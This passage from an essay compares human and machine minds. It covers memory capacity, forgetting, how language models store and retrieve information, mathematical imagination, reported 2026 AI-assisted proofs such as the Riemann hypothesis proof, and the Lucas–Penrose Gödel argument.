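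People with exceptional memories can be consistent in what they recall and still be wrong, however. In 2013 Lawrence Patihis and colleagues gave them several tests designed to produce false memories. In one, participants study a list of words such as *bed*, *rest*, *tired* and *dream*, and many later remember seeing *sleep*, which was not on it. In another, they see photographs of an event and then read an account with some incorrect details. The people with exceptional memories were about as likely as anyone else to form false memories. They evidently reconstruct the past as other people do, although slower forgetting gives them much more material to reconstruct it from.

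It is also unclear why they are not overwhelmed. Talbot, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, suggested that such people are unusually good at keeping unwanted memories out of consciousness, and examined the idea in a single case. AJ's complaint suggests that this control is far from complete. If the suggestion is right, a large autobiographical memory is comfortable only if the ability to keep memories out of mind is also enhanced, much as Locke thought very sharp eyes would need an adjustable focus.

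### Whether forgetting helps people think

A more serious worry is that a memory that keeps everything might interfere with abstract thought. The usual example is Solomon Shereshevsky, known as S., whom the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied for decades and described in *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968). S. could repeat long tables of numbers and recall lists from years earlier. Each word or number produced a vivid image, often with a colour, taste or texture. He found faces hard to recognise because their expressions kept changing, and figures of speech confused him because he pictured them literally. He once memorised a table of numbers as a set of images without noticing that its rows followed a simple sequence.

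Jorge Luis Borges took the idea further in "Funes the Memorious", a 1942 short story about a young man who falls from a horse and afterwards remembers everything. It bothers Funes that the word "dog" covers so many different animals, and even that a dog seen from the side has the same name when seen from the front a minute later. The narrator suspects that Funes is not very capable of thought, because thinking requires people to ignore differences.

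Funes is fictional and S. was one man, so neither is strong evidence. S. remembered a great deal, but his senses also ran together, so words came with distracting images. Those images alone could explain his trouble with metaphors, even if he had later forgotten them. AJ is a counterexample to the idea that retaining detail prevents abstraction. She could describe in general terms how her memory worked, which requires the kind of thinking that Funes lacks.

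Blake Richards and Paul Frankland made a better argument in *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (2017). They argued that the purpose of memory is to guide decisions, and that forgetting helps in two ways. It weakens outdated information, such as where a shop used to be. It also prevents what statisticians call *overfitting*, in which a rule matches past cases so closely that it predicts new ones badly.

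Suppose that each observation *y* depends on some quantity *x* through a simple rule plus an accident:

*y* = *f*(*x*) + *ε*,

where *ε* is the accident and differs every time. With ten observations at different values of *x*, someone can always find a curve complicated enough to pass through all ten points. That curve has absorbed the accidents along with the rule, and since the next accident will be different, its predictions are likely to be poor. A straight line that misses every point slightly may do much better. Richards and Frankland think that by losing details, the brain ends up with something more like the line.

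This is a convincing reason for a memory to forget if the same store has to keep the details and make the predictions. It is much less convincing for a mind with separate stores. A scientist can draw a line through ten points and keep the original measurements without making the line less accurate. If the next twenty observations show that the line should have been a curve, the scientist can fit a curve to all thirty points, which someone who had kept only the line could not do.

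A mind of this sort would still have to decide when to use the details and when to use the gist, and it would need dates on its records so that it did not rely on outdated information. Forgetting is only one way to make such a memory easier to manage. Many neuroscientists think that the brain already partly separates these tasks, with the hippocampus quickly recording particular episodes and the cortex slowly extracting what they have in common. So a human mind that kept far more detail might not need a completely new organisation, provided that its general knowledge still formed separately.

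### How language models store information

A language model can draw on information from its parameters, its *context window* or searchable records. The parameters normally stay fixed after release. The context window holds the text the model is currently processing, which includes the user's request, any accompanying documents and whatever the model has written so far. Searchable records are files, databases or web pages outside the model. The system searches them and copies the results into the context window.

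A model's parameters, context window and external storage correspond only partly to a person's long-term memory, working memory and notebooks. A context window can hold a whole book word for word, which no human working memory could do. And people can form long-term memories of their experiences, whereas a conversation ordinarily leaves a model's parameters unchanged.

Researchers have measured how much the parameters can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on strings of random symbols. Because random strings have no pattern to learn, a model can predict them well only by memorising them. If *H*(*X*) is the information in the strings, and *H*(*X* | *M*) is the information that someone with access to the trained model *M* would still need in order to write them out, then the amount that the model has memorised is

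*H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *M*).

Morris and colleagues increased the number of strings until the amount memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

How much a model can store per parameter depends a good deal on the task. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and measured 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but 1 bit when it appeared 100 times (*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, 2026). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for models that memorised random labels. The table shows what each figure would mean for a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

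| What the models memorised | Bits per parameter | Total for 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | about 0.8 | about 6 billion bits |
| Invented biographies, each fact seen 100 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 8 billion bits |
| Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 16 billion bits |
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | about 3.6 | about 29 billion bits |

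The obvious human figure to compare comes from Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*. Thomas Landauer used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and then took a test. He subtracted what they could have guessed and divided the rest by the time they had spent studying. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains that the answer was close to two bits per second for every kind of material. At that rate, someone who is awake for 16 hours a day over 70 years would take in

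2 × 57,600 × 365 × 70 ≈ 2.9 billion bits.

Landauer's own estimates, which also allowed for forgetting, were around 1 billion. By these numbers, even the lowest figure in the table is more than a person retains in a lifetime, and the highest is about ten to thirty times as much.

The comparison is very rough. Merkle considered Landauer's estimate accurate only to within a factor of about ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. The model figures come from much smaller models and count bits of any kind, including random ones. The biggest difficulty is that Landauer measured what people can show they have learned, while Morris and colleagues measured the most that a model can be made to hold. Landauer titled a follow-up paper *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. Merkle mentions estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ connections between the brain's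 nerve cells, and if each stored even one bit, the brain's physical capacity would be at least several hundred times that of the 8-billion-parameter model. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts so flexibly because they have much more hardware than they need for storage.

It seems safe to conclude that machines can hold as much factual information as a person remembers, and that their capacity grows roughly in proportion to their number of parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database. Models have a larger store than people but fill it much less efficiently, since people often remember an interesting fact after hearing it once.

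When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models at first memorised particular passages. Once there was more text than their parameters could hold, they memorised individual passages less and began to learn general patterns. A shortage of space in a single store therefore seems to encourage generalisation, as Richards and Frankland argued. The same systems can also search exact records, so they can generalise without giving up the details.

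### Long texts and new facts

A large context window is only useful if a model can find what is in it. Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested this in *NoLiMa* (2025) by hiding one statement in a long text and asking a question that shared almost no words with it. For example, the text might say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character has been to Dresden. Nearly all the models did much worse as the text grew longer, well before it reached the maximum length their developers advertised. Those models are now old, and the result doesn't establish a permanent limit, but it shows that a system can fail to use relevant information even when that information is in its context window.

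Developers can add knowledge after training by continuing to train a model on new material, but this can damage what it learned earlier, because the same parameters store many things at once. Researchers have known about this problem, called *catastrophic forgetting*, since the 1980s. They have also located some individual facts in a model's parameters and edited them directly. It is often easier to put new information in a searchable record. The model can then look up yesterday's news, but doing so does not change its parameters, so it cannot use the news if the search fails.

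Searchable records also produce different errors from parameters. A record normally comes back exactly as someone stored it, including any mistakes. When a model answers from its parameters, it calculates afresh which words are likely, so it can state a false date as fluently as a true one. This is a little like the way people reconstruct memories, and it goes wrong in a similar way, by filling gaps with something plausible.

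### Reading times

Differences in memory can also show up in something as simple as reading the next word. People slow down at words they do not expect, and psycholinguists, who study how people process language, use language models to predict where this will happen. They calculate each word's *surprisal*,

−log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gives the word in its context. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. One might expect better models to predict human reading times better, and for a while it seemed that they might.

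Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite for thirteen models of that period. Models that were larger and better at predicting text were worse at predicting how long people took to read it. The larger models underestimated how long people take to read names. Oh and Schuler attributed this to the models having memorised many word sequences during training, which let them predict names that make human readers pause. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models matched people best after training on about two billion words or pieces of words, then became less like human readers with further training.

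Later researchers tried giving models a memory that fades. Christian Clark, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler (2024) trained models in which earlier words had less influence the further back they were, and this improved the match with human reading times. Abishek Thamma and Micha Heilbron (2025) also made the memory of recent words fade, using models trained on about as much language as a child might encounter. Their models learned language better, which gives some support to the idea that forgetting can help a learner, but predicted reading times worse. The two kinds of fading had opposite effects on the match with human reading times, which suggests that a human-sized memory is not enough to make a model read like a person.

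### More of the same memory, or another kind

Memory capacity is the clearest case of a difference in degree. People vary in how much they remember, and AJ remembered far more of her past than most people do, yet her mind was still recognisably human. A mind that retained a thousand times as much would need better ways to search its memories, but nothing suggests that it would have to store them in a fundamentally different way.

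Reliability is harder to increase in this way. In principle, one can build a reliable memory out of unreliable parts by keeping several copies and going with the majority. If each of three copies is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³,

which reduces an error rate of 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. More copies would reduce it further. This works only if the copies go wrong independently, and human memories generally do not. When a misleading account changes how someone remembers an event, remembering it again tends to produce the same mistake with more confidence. The most direct remedy is to store an exact copy somewhere that later thoughts cannot alter. That is a different mechanism from human recall, although people have long had the use of it in the form of writing. A superintelligence with perfectly reliable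 memory would probably rely on the same remedy, with much faster access to its records than a person has to a notebook or perhaps even to a memory implant.

Simultaneous access to everything in memory is the best reason to expect a superintelligence to be a different kind of mind. Hundreds of hours of practice gave Faloon bigger chunks and better ways of arranging them, but he still worked with three or four at a time. A *transformer*, the standard design for language models, can draw directly on every earlier piece of text in view as it processes each new one. This takes one comparison for every pair of pieces, or about 5 billion for a text of 100,000 pieces. The model repeats these comparisons many times across its layers, which takes a lot of computation but is feasible. In the tests with long texts, though, models sometimes failed to draw on the right piece.

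The number of items a mind can hold in mind at once is a quantity, so the difference could count as one of degree. But much of the organisation of human thought exists because that number is so small. People make outlines, split problems into parts and name complicated ideas so that they can handle each as a single chunk. A mind that could consider thousands of things at once might have little use for these habits, and its thinking could be organised quite differently. Alternatively, if experts can partly make up for a small working memory by retrieving things quickly, as Chase and Ericsson's later theory suggests, a mind with extremely fast retrieval might keep its human organisation, still working with four chunks at a time, and get through as much as a mind that considered everything at once.

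## Abstract mathematical imagination

A square has four corners and four edges, and a cube has eight corners and twelve edges. Geometers also study the *tesseract*, a cube in four dimensions, which nobody has ever seen. To get from a square to a cube, take two squares and join each corner of one to the matching corner of the other. The same recipe turns two cubes into a tesseract. If a figure has *V* corners and *E* edges, the next one has

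2*V* corners and 2*E* + *V* edges,

so a tesseract has 16 corners and 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges. Someone who has followed this knows a definite fact about an object they cannot picture, and could go on to a cube in a hundred dimensions.

Abstract mathematical imagination is the capacity to form structures that nobody can perceive and to transform them in thought. People clearly differ in this capacity, but it is harder to study than memory. Psychologists have no equivalent of the digit-span memory test for it, so nobody can say that one mathematician has twice as much of it as another.

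### Faculties borrowed from ordinary life

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard asked colleagues how they thought and discussed their answers in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). Most of those he asked in America thought in vague images and used few words or algebraic signs. Albert Einstein replied that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. He worked with images, some visual and some "muscular", and had to look for words afterwards.

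Hadamard also described what he saw when he thought through Euclid's proof that the prime numbers never run out. Multiplying the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 gives 2,310, and adding 1 gives 2,311. Dividing 2,311 by any of the five leaves a remainder of 1, so any prime that divides it must be a new one. Hadamard saw the five primes as a confused mass, their product as a point some way off, and 2,311 as a second point slightly beyond the first. He saw the new prime as a place somewhere between the mass and the first point.

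This picture contains no numbers and would not convince anyone. It is even misleading here, because 2,311 is itself prime, so the new prime belongs at the second point. Hadamard said he needed the image to keep the whole argument in view at once. The image has four parts, about as many as working memory can hold, which may be why it is so sparse.

The American geometer William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), gave a fuller account of where such images come from. He thought that mathematicians use several mental faculties that people have for other purposes. One is language, and many students remember the quadratic formula as a chant. Another is the sense of space and movement, which he thought works better on imagined structures large enough to walk around in than on small ones. A third is the sense of process, which lets people think of a function as an action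 that turns one thing into another, or remember a proof as a series of things to do.

Each faculty gives a different way of understanding the same idea. The derivative of a function can be understood as the slope of a line touching its graph, the speed at one instant, what the curve looks like under stronger and stronger microscopes, or a set of rules for manipulating symbols. Thurston remembered learning each of these separately and having to reconcile it with the others. Most of the differences disappear once mathematicians write a precise definition, so a reader who has only the definition misses some of these ways of understanding the derivative.

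Thurston also described how mathematicians manage with limited working memory by dividing proofs into intermediate results and naming things. The word "manifold" replaced a description involving ten determinants. Such a name is a chunk, much like Faloon's running times, except that a whole profession can share it. Much of the growth in human mathematical imagination since Euclid must have come from better chunks, because there is no reason to think that brains have improved.

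These are the recollections of a few famous people, so they warrant some caution. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), a paper on visual thinking in mathematics, notes that Thurston was replying to critics who had used his own work as an example of insufficient proof. It also repeats Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor's complaint that writers on mathematics tend to tell the subject's story through great names. An ordinary algebraist who thinks mostly in symbols would be less likely to appear in such a story.

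### What mathematicians' brains do

Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene (2016) looked for the faculties in the brain. They scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics of similar standing while both groups listened to statements and judged them true, false or meaningless. Some statements were about algebra, analysis, geometry or topology, and others about subjects such as history.

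When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose in the same brain regions for all four fields. These regions lie towards the back and sides of the brain and in the frontal lobes, mostly outside the areas that handle language. They also respond to plain numbers. One of them, the intraparietal sulcus, is the region researchers most often report in simple number tasks, according to *The brain-structural correlates of mathematical expertise*. The other academics did not show this pattern for the advanced statements, which they could not follow.

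Advanced mathematics therefore seems to reuse circuits that people have for number and space, as Thurston's account would predict. This finding fits less well with the importance he gave to language, although the mathematicians must have used language to understand the statements. *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* reports that when people listened to sequences of two sounds, activity in mathematical regions varied with the complexity of the pattern. These regions may process structure in general, including structure that is neither numerical nor spatial.

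The scans leave much unresolved. Judging a statement in a few seconds is very different from inventing a theory, and two tasks can activate the same brain region even if it does something different in each.

Blind mathematicians show that abstract mathematical imagination does not require sight. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight in infancy, held Newton's old chair at Cambridge in the eighteenth century and lectured on optics. Bernard Morin, blind from the age of six, worked on how to turn a sphere inside out, which most sighted people find impossible to picture. The surface may pass through itself but must not be torn or creased. Stephen Smale had proved in the 1950s that this was possible, but his proof gave no usable picture of how to do it. Morin helped find an explicit method and made clay models of the stages.

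Amalric, Dehaene and a colleague later scanned three blind mathematicians, one of them blind from birth, and found activity in the same brain regions as in sighted ones. But blind people still have touch, movement and a sense of where things are, and Morin evidently used all of them. His case shows that mathematical imagination can exist without sight, one of the senses that normally contribute to it. A mind that had never had a body or a location would be a much more demanding test.

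### Finding the way in four dimensions

If people build their mathematical imagination out of a sense of space that evolved in three dimensions, it might be limited to three dimensions. Tyson Aflalo and Michael Graziano tested this in 2008 with a four-dimensional computer maze, an experiment described in the review *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces*. Five adults moved through the maze on a flat screen, which showed it in projection, as a drawing shows a cube. Colours between red and blue marked position along the fourth dimension, with its ends labelled "hot" and "cold". At the end of each maze, the participants had to point back to where they had started.

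Suppose that a corridor takes someone 3 units forward, 2 to the right, 1 up and 2 towards hot. The way back is

(−3, −2, −1, −2).

A person who ignored the fourth dimension would point along (−3, −2, −1, 0), about 28 degrees away from the correct direction. The size of a person's error therefore indicates whether they are using all four dimensions.

The participants practised at home for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks, and learned after each attempt how far off they had been. In the laboratory they improved quickly over about the first 20 trials, levelled off, and improved again after about 160. They did better than two simulated navigators that Aflalo and Graziano designed to solve the task using only three-dimensional reasoning.

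Michael Ambinder and colleagues (2009) asked for simpler judgements and gave participants almost no practice. Using virtual reality, participants viewed line segments in a four-dimensional space and estimated their lengths and the angles between them, without learning whether they were right. Their answers took account of the fourth dimension, and the pattern of those answers suggested that they were using a sense of space rather than algebra.

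Neither experiment proves that anyone can see in four dimensions. Five people is a very small sample, and someone in the maze could have done fairly well by keeping a separate running total of hot and cold. The results of Ambinder and colleagues make such a shortcut less likely for judging lengths and angles, but those tasks are much easier than a maze. Aflalo and Graziano's modest and rather plausible interpretation was that the brain may contain general rules for handling spatial information instead of a fixed map of three dimensions, and that people can apply these rules to an unfamiliar space after practice.

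If so, part of human spatial imagination is less tied to the human environment than it seems, and a mind with more practice and working memory might extend it much further using the same rules. There is no obvious point at which adding another dimension would require a different mental faculty.

### Adding on a clock face

Language models let researchers compare methods, because researchers can look inside them. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines how three fairly small models add whole numbers from 0 to 99. The most accurate model got 98.0 per cent of the 10,000 possible sums right, and the other two each got about four in five right.

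A language model turns each number it reads into a long list of internal values. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that one part of this list grows steadily with the number, while other parts trace circles, returning to the same point each time the number increases by 2, 5, 10 or 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. To add two numbers, the models seem to turn the circles like the hands of a clock.

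Take 27 + 48. On a dial with 100 positions, each number is a turn of 3.6 degrees for every unit:

27 × 3.6° + 48 × 3.6° = 97.2° + 172.8° = 270°,

which is position 75. The trouble is that neighbouring answers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slightly inaccurate dial might point to 74 or 76. On a dial with 10 positions, each unit is 36 degrees. Here 27 goes to position 7 and 48 to position 8, and the two turns make

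252° + 288° = 540°,

or one full circle and 180 degrees. That is position 5, so the answer ends in 5. The dial with 2 positions points to odd, and the one with 5 positions points to a multiple of 5. A rough reading from the large dial and exact readings from the small ones together leave only 75. The part that grows steadily can then distinguish 75 from 175, which would look the same on every dial.

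Kantamneni and Tegmark did more than notice a pattern. They ran a model on a different sum, replaced its internal values for one number with values calculated from their helix, and checked how far its output moved towards the answer for the original number. This had most of the effect of copying over the model's real values. They could not find the exact step at which the model combines the two turns, though they suspect that it relies on identities such as

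cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

Ziming Liu and colleagues had already found circles in 2022 in much simpler networks that had learned *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a twelve-hour clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues then worked out the rotation method, later called the Clock. Other small networks use a different method, called the Pizza, for the same task. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues have argued that larger models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb rather than a single procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods a model uses.

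Although children aren't taught to add this way, the method is less foreign than it looks, as Kantamneni and Tegmark observe. When we count, the last digit also repeats every ten numbers, and the digit before it every hundred. A car's old-fashioned mileage counter adds by turning wheels. People use digits because ten well-separated positions are easier to read accurately than one long scale, and the models may use small circles for much the same reason.

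A different method is therefore weak evidence of a different kind of capacity. Two people can reach 75 by different routes, one by adding 30 and 45 and the other by carrying a 1, and nobody concludes that they have different kinds of mind. Method matters more when it changes what a mind can work out, how quickly the effort required grows, or how the mind fails. Adding by rotation doesn't change which sums have answers, but an observer who assumes the human method can be badly wrong about how the sum was done, and so can a model that describes its own arithmetic.

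### Machine proofs in late 2026

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that a model had solved ten open problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public list of them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. The model had found solutions that people had already published. This search was useful, but it relied more on memory than on imagination.

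A year later the results were harder to explain this way. Until then, developers had mostly measured progress with benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems whose answers the setters know. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026), OpenAI turned increasingly to open problems after its models' scores on existing benchmarks stopped being informative. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 of them, and on 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results.

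*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews OpenAI's claims. The company says that its model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Counting all 372 as successes, the success rate across the full set of 4,000 problems is about one in eleven. Only 21 per cent of the results are counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by trying enough cases. Most of the others are general arguments. The average result took about three hours of computing on OpenAI's most capable public service.

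OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who thinks people should treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

The most striking manuscript concerned the *Riemann hypothesis*, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and Riemann guessed that they all lie on the line at ½. The OpenAI model produced a 199-page proof that no zero lies beyond ⅞. Mathematicians can estimate how many primes there are below a number *x*, and the result limits the error of that estimate to roughly *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10¹⁶, that is about 10¹⁴. The full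 hypothesis would make the limit roughly a million times smaller.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of computer code. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* outlines the idea. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced this technique with a long chain of transformations, and Claude found how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

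So a person chose the starting point and much of the direction. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, comparing the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The October manuscripts are better evidence of what a model can do with little guidance, if OpenAI's account of them is right.

### Proofs that machines check and proofs that people understand

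Alpöge's code is in Lean, a programming language for writing *formal proofs*, in which every line follows from earlier ones by a rule so simple that a computer can check it mechanically, whatever the proof is about. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that AI systems only recently learned to translate ordinary mathematics into this form. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and by November they could do it in 30 hours.

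The day after Alpöge's announcement, the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified both his statement of the hypothesis and its proof, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported. They used several independently written checkers. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

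The October manuscripts are more mixed. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of the problems, while Quanta Magazine reports formal proofs for about a third of the results. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. International Business Times noted in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* that the outside panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted did not endorse the findings.

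Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement matches the famous problem, which is difficult. The written argument may also differ from the formal one. In September OpenAI had released a solution to a well-known problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Anders Hansen and colleagues at Cambridge found that its Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but the proof in the paper is different from the one in the code.

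None of this checking requires anyone to understand why a theorem is true. Thurston had made the point about the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. He thought that mathematicians were unhappy because they wanted to understand the result, and that few of them doubted it. Thurston described mathematicians' work as "finding ways for *people* to understand and think about mathematics".

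By that standard, much of the work of 2026 was still unfinished after the AI systems had produced their results. A committee of five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. They said they did not claim to understand it fully, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Alpöge admits he has not mastered parts of his own proof, and the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof in that condition.

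Still, humans had already produced mathematics that no single person had ever fully understood. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its proof took many people decades and fills tens of thousands of pages. An AI company that formalised the proof in November reported 96 errors in the published papers, all minor.

Long machine proofs can also shrink quickly. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team reduced the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that built on simplifications by others but left one necessary estimate unproved. Much of the original proof was padding, so its length was a poor guide to how complicated the argument had to be.

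### Familiar ideas, long calculation or new concepts

If the machine proofs depended on concepts that no human could form, they would be good evidence for a different kind of mathematical imagination. Experts have found little sign of this so far. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said of the October result on zeta that "it uses a lot of things that people had toyed with". He thought people might have lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that his first impression of the full Riemann proof was different, and that he expected it to contain less familiar methods. He had seen it for only a few days at most.

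The physicist Edward Witten made a similar comment about the Yang–Mills proof, which extends methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Those methods faced no obvious obstacle but were extremely complicated, and Witten believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". On this view, the machine did what a team of unusually patient specialists could have done. That is at least the beginning of what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, and it differs from human mathematics in degree.

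The number theorist Ana Caraiani called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built. Dongryul Kim, also a number theorist, was less comfortable about the October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem. He said the result had made his own work easier, but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. Both comments come from a Financial Times report that 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) summarises.

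In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search through possible chess moves, which went deeper than any human's. Zador is a neuroscientist and says he is not a mathematician. He recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need new mathematics or a new connection between fields. Zador writes that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics.

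The comparison with Deep Blue helps only up to a point. Suppose each step of a proof offers just ten sensible things to try. A proof of 100 steps then has 10¹⁰⁰ possible paths, more than any computer could examine, and the real proofs are far longer. A system that finds such a proof must be very good at telling which few paths are worth following. Thurston called this ability in people intuition and association, a sense that one thing is like another without knowing why. Speed alone does not explain how a language model picks out those paths.

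The breadth of the models' knowledge probably matters more. Thurston described how the basic concepts of one branch of mathematics are often foreign to people in another, and how valuable the few people who know several branches are. The models are trained on the whole literature. If many open problems needed only a combination of tools that no single person happened to know, a mind with a very large memory and ordinary mathematical intuition could solve large numbers of them. That would explain why so many results appeared at once and why the ideas in them look familiar.

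On the evidence so far, the machines' advantage is mostly one of degree, in breadth, speed and persistence, though a large enough difference of degree can produce abilities that no person has. Nobody has yet shown a machine inventing concepts on the scale of "group" or "manifold", which changed what later mathematicians could think about. The results of 2026 answered questions that people had asked, largely in terms that people had defined. A good sign of an advantage beyond degree would be mathematicians adopting a machine's definition because they found they could not do without it.

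Researchers also know little about the methods models use in abstract mathematics. Kantamneni and Tegmark explained how small models add two-digit numbers, but nobody has published a comparable explanation of how a model represents a four-dimensional surface or the zeta function. The model might use something like Hadamard's confused mass and distant points, or something with no human counterpart.

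### Gödel's theorem and human insight

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human mathematical insight is not computation, and the mathematician Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). If they were right, no computer could have this insight, whatever program it ran, even an emulation of a human brain. A superintelligence running on a computer would therefore differ radically from an enhanced human mind, however many theorems it proved.

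The argument starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Let *F* be a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. Suppose *F* can express ordinary arithmetic and is *consistent*, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct a statement *G* about whole numbers that is true exactly when *F* does not prove *G*.

Suppose *F* proved *G*. A proof can be checked step by step, and *F* is strong enough to do the checking, so *F* would also prove that it proves *G*. But this amounts to proving the negation of *G*, so *F* would be inconsistent. A consistent *F* therefore cannot prove *G*. Since *G* is true exactly when *F* does not prove it, *G* is true.

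Lucas argued that whatever a machine can prove corresponds to some formal system *F*. A person who understands Gödel's theorem can see that that system's Gödel sentence, *G*, is true, but the machine cannot prove it. The same reasoning applies to any machine, so he concluded that no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that the person has established less than it seems. The reasoning shows only that

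if *F* is consistent, then *G* is true,

and *F* can prove that conditional statement too. To drop the "if", someone has to know that *F* is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent *F* cannot prove its own consistency. For a simple system such as elementary arithmetic, people have good reasons to believe that it is consistent, but a machine using a stronger system could prove the same thing. The case that Lucas needs is the one in which *F* captures everything that the person themselves can prove. Such a system would be enormously complicated, and there is no reason to think that anyone could recognise it as consistent, or even recognise it as their own.

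Being certain that axioms are consistent does not guarantee that they are. Gottlob Frege spent years on the axioms on which he based arithmetic without seeing the contradiction that Bertrand Russell found in them in 1902. Lucas answered that an inconsistent system can prove anything, while people do not assert just anything, so they cannot be inconsistent systems. But people who meet a contradiction usually stop and revise something, and a programmer could make a machine do the same.

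Penrose tried to avoid the difficulty by considering only what mathematicians could establish beyond doubt, setting aside their individual mistakes. This still assumes that mathematicians can know their own methods are sound. David Chalmers argued in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not the mind is a machine, so it is a poor basis for concluding that the mind is not a machine.

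The machine proofs of 2026 do not directly refute Lucas or Penrose, who argued that human mathematicians have an insight no computation can match. Each formal proof lies within a fixed system, and both men accepted that a machine could in principle find any such proof. But the machine proofs make their argument matter less in practice, because this insight, if it exists, did not help humans prove the Riemann hypothesis first.

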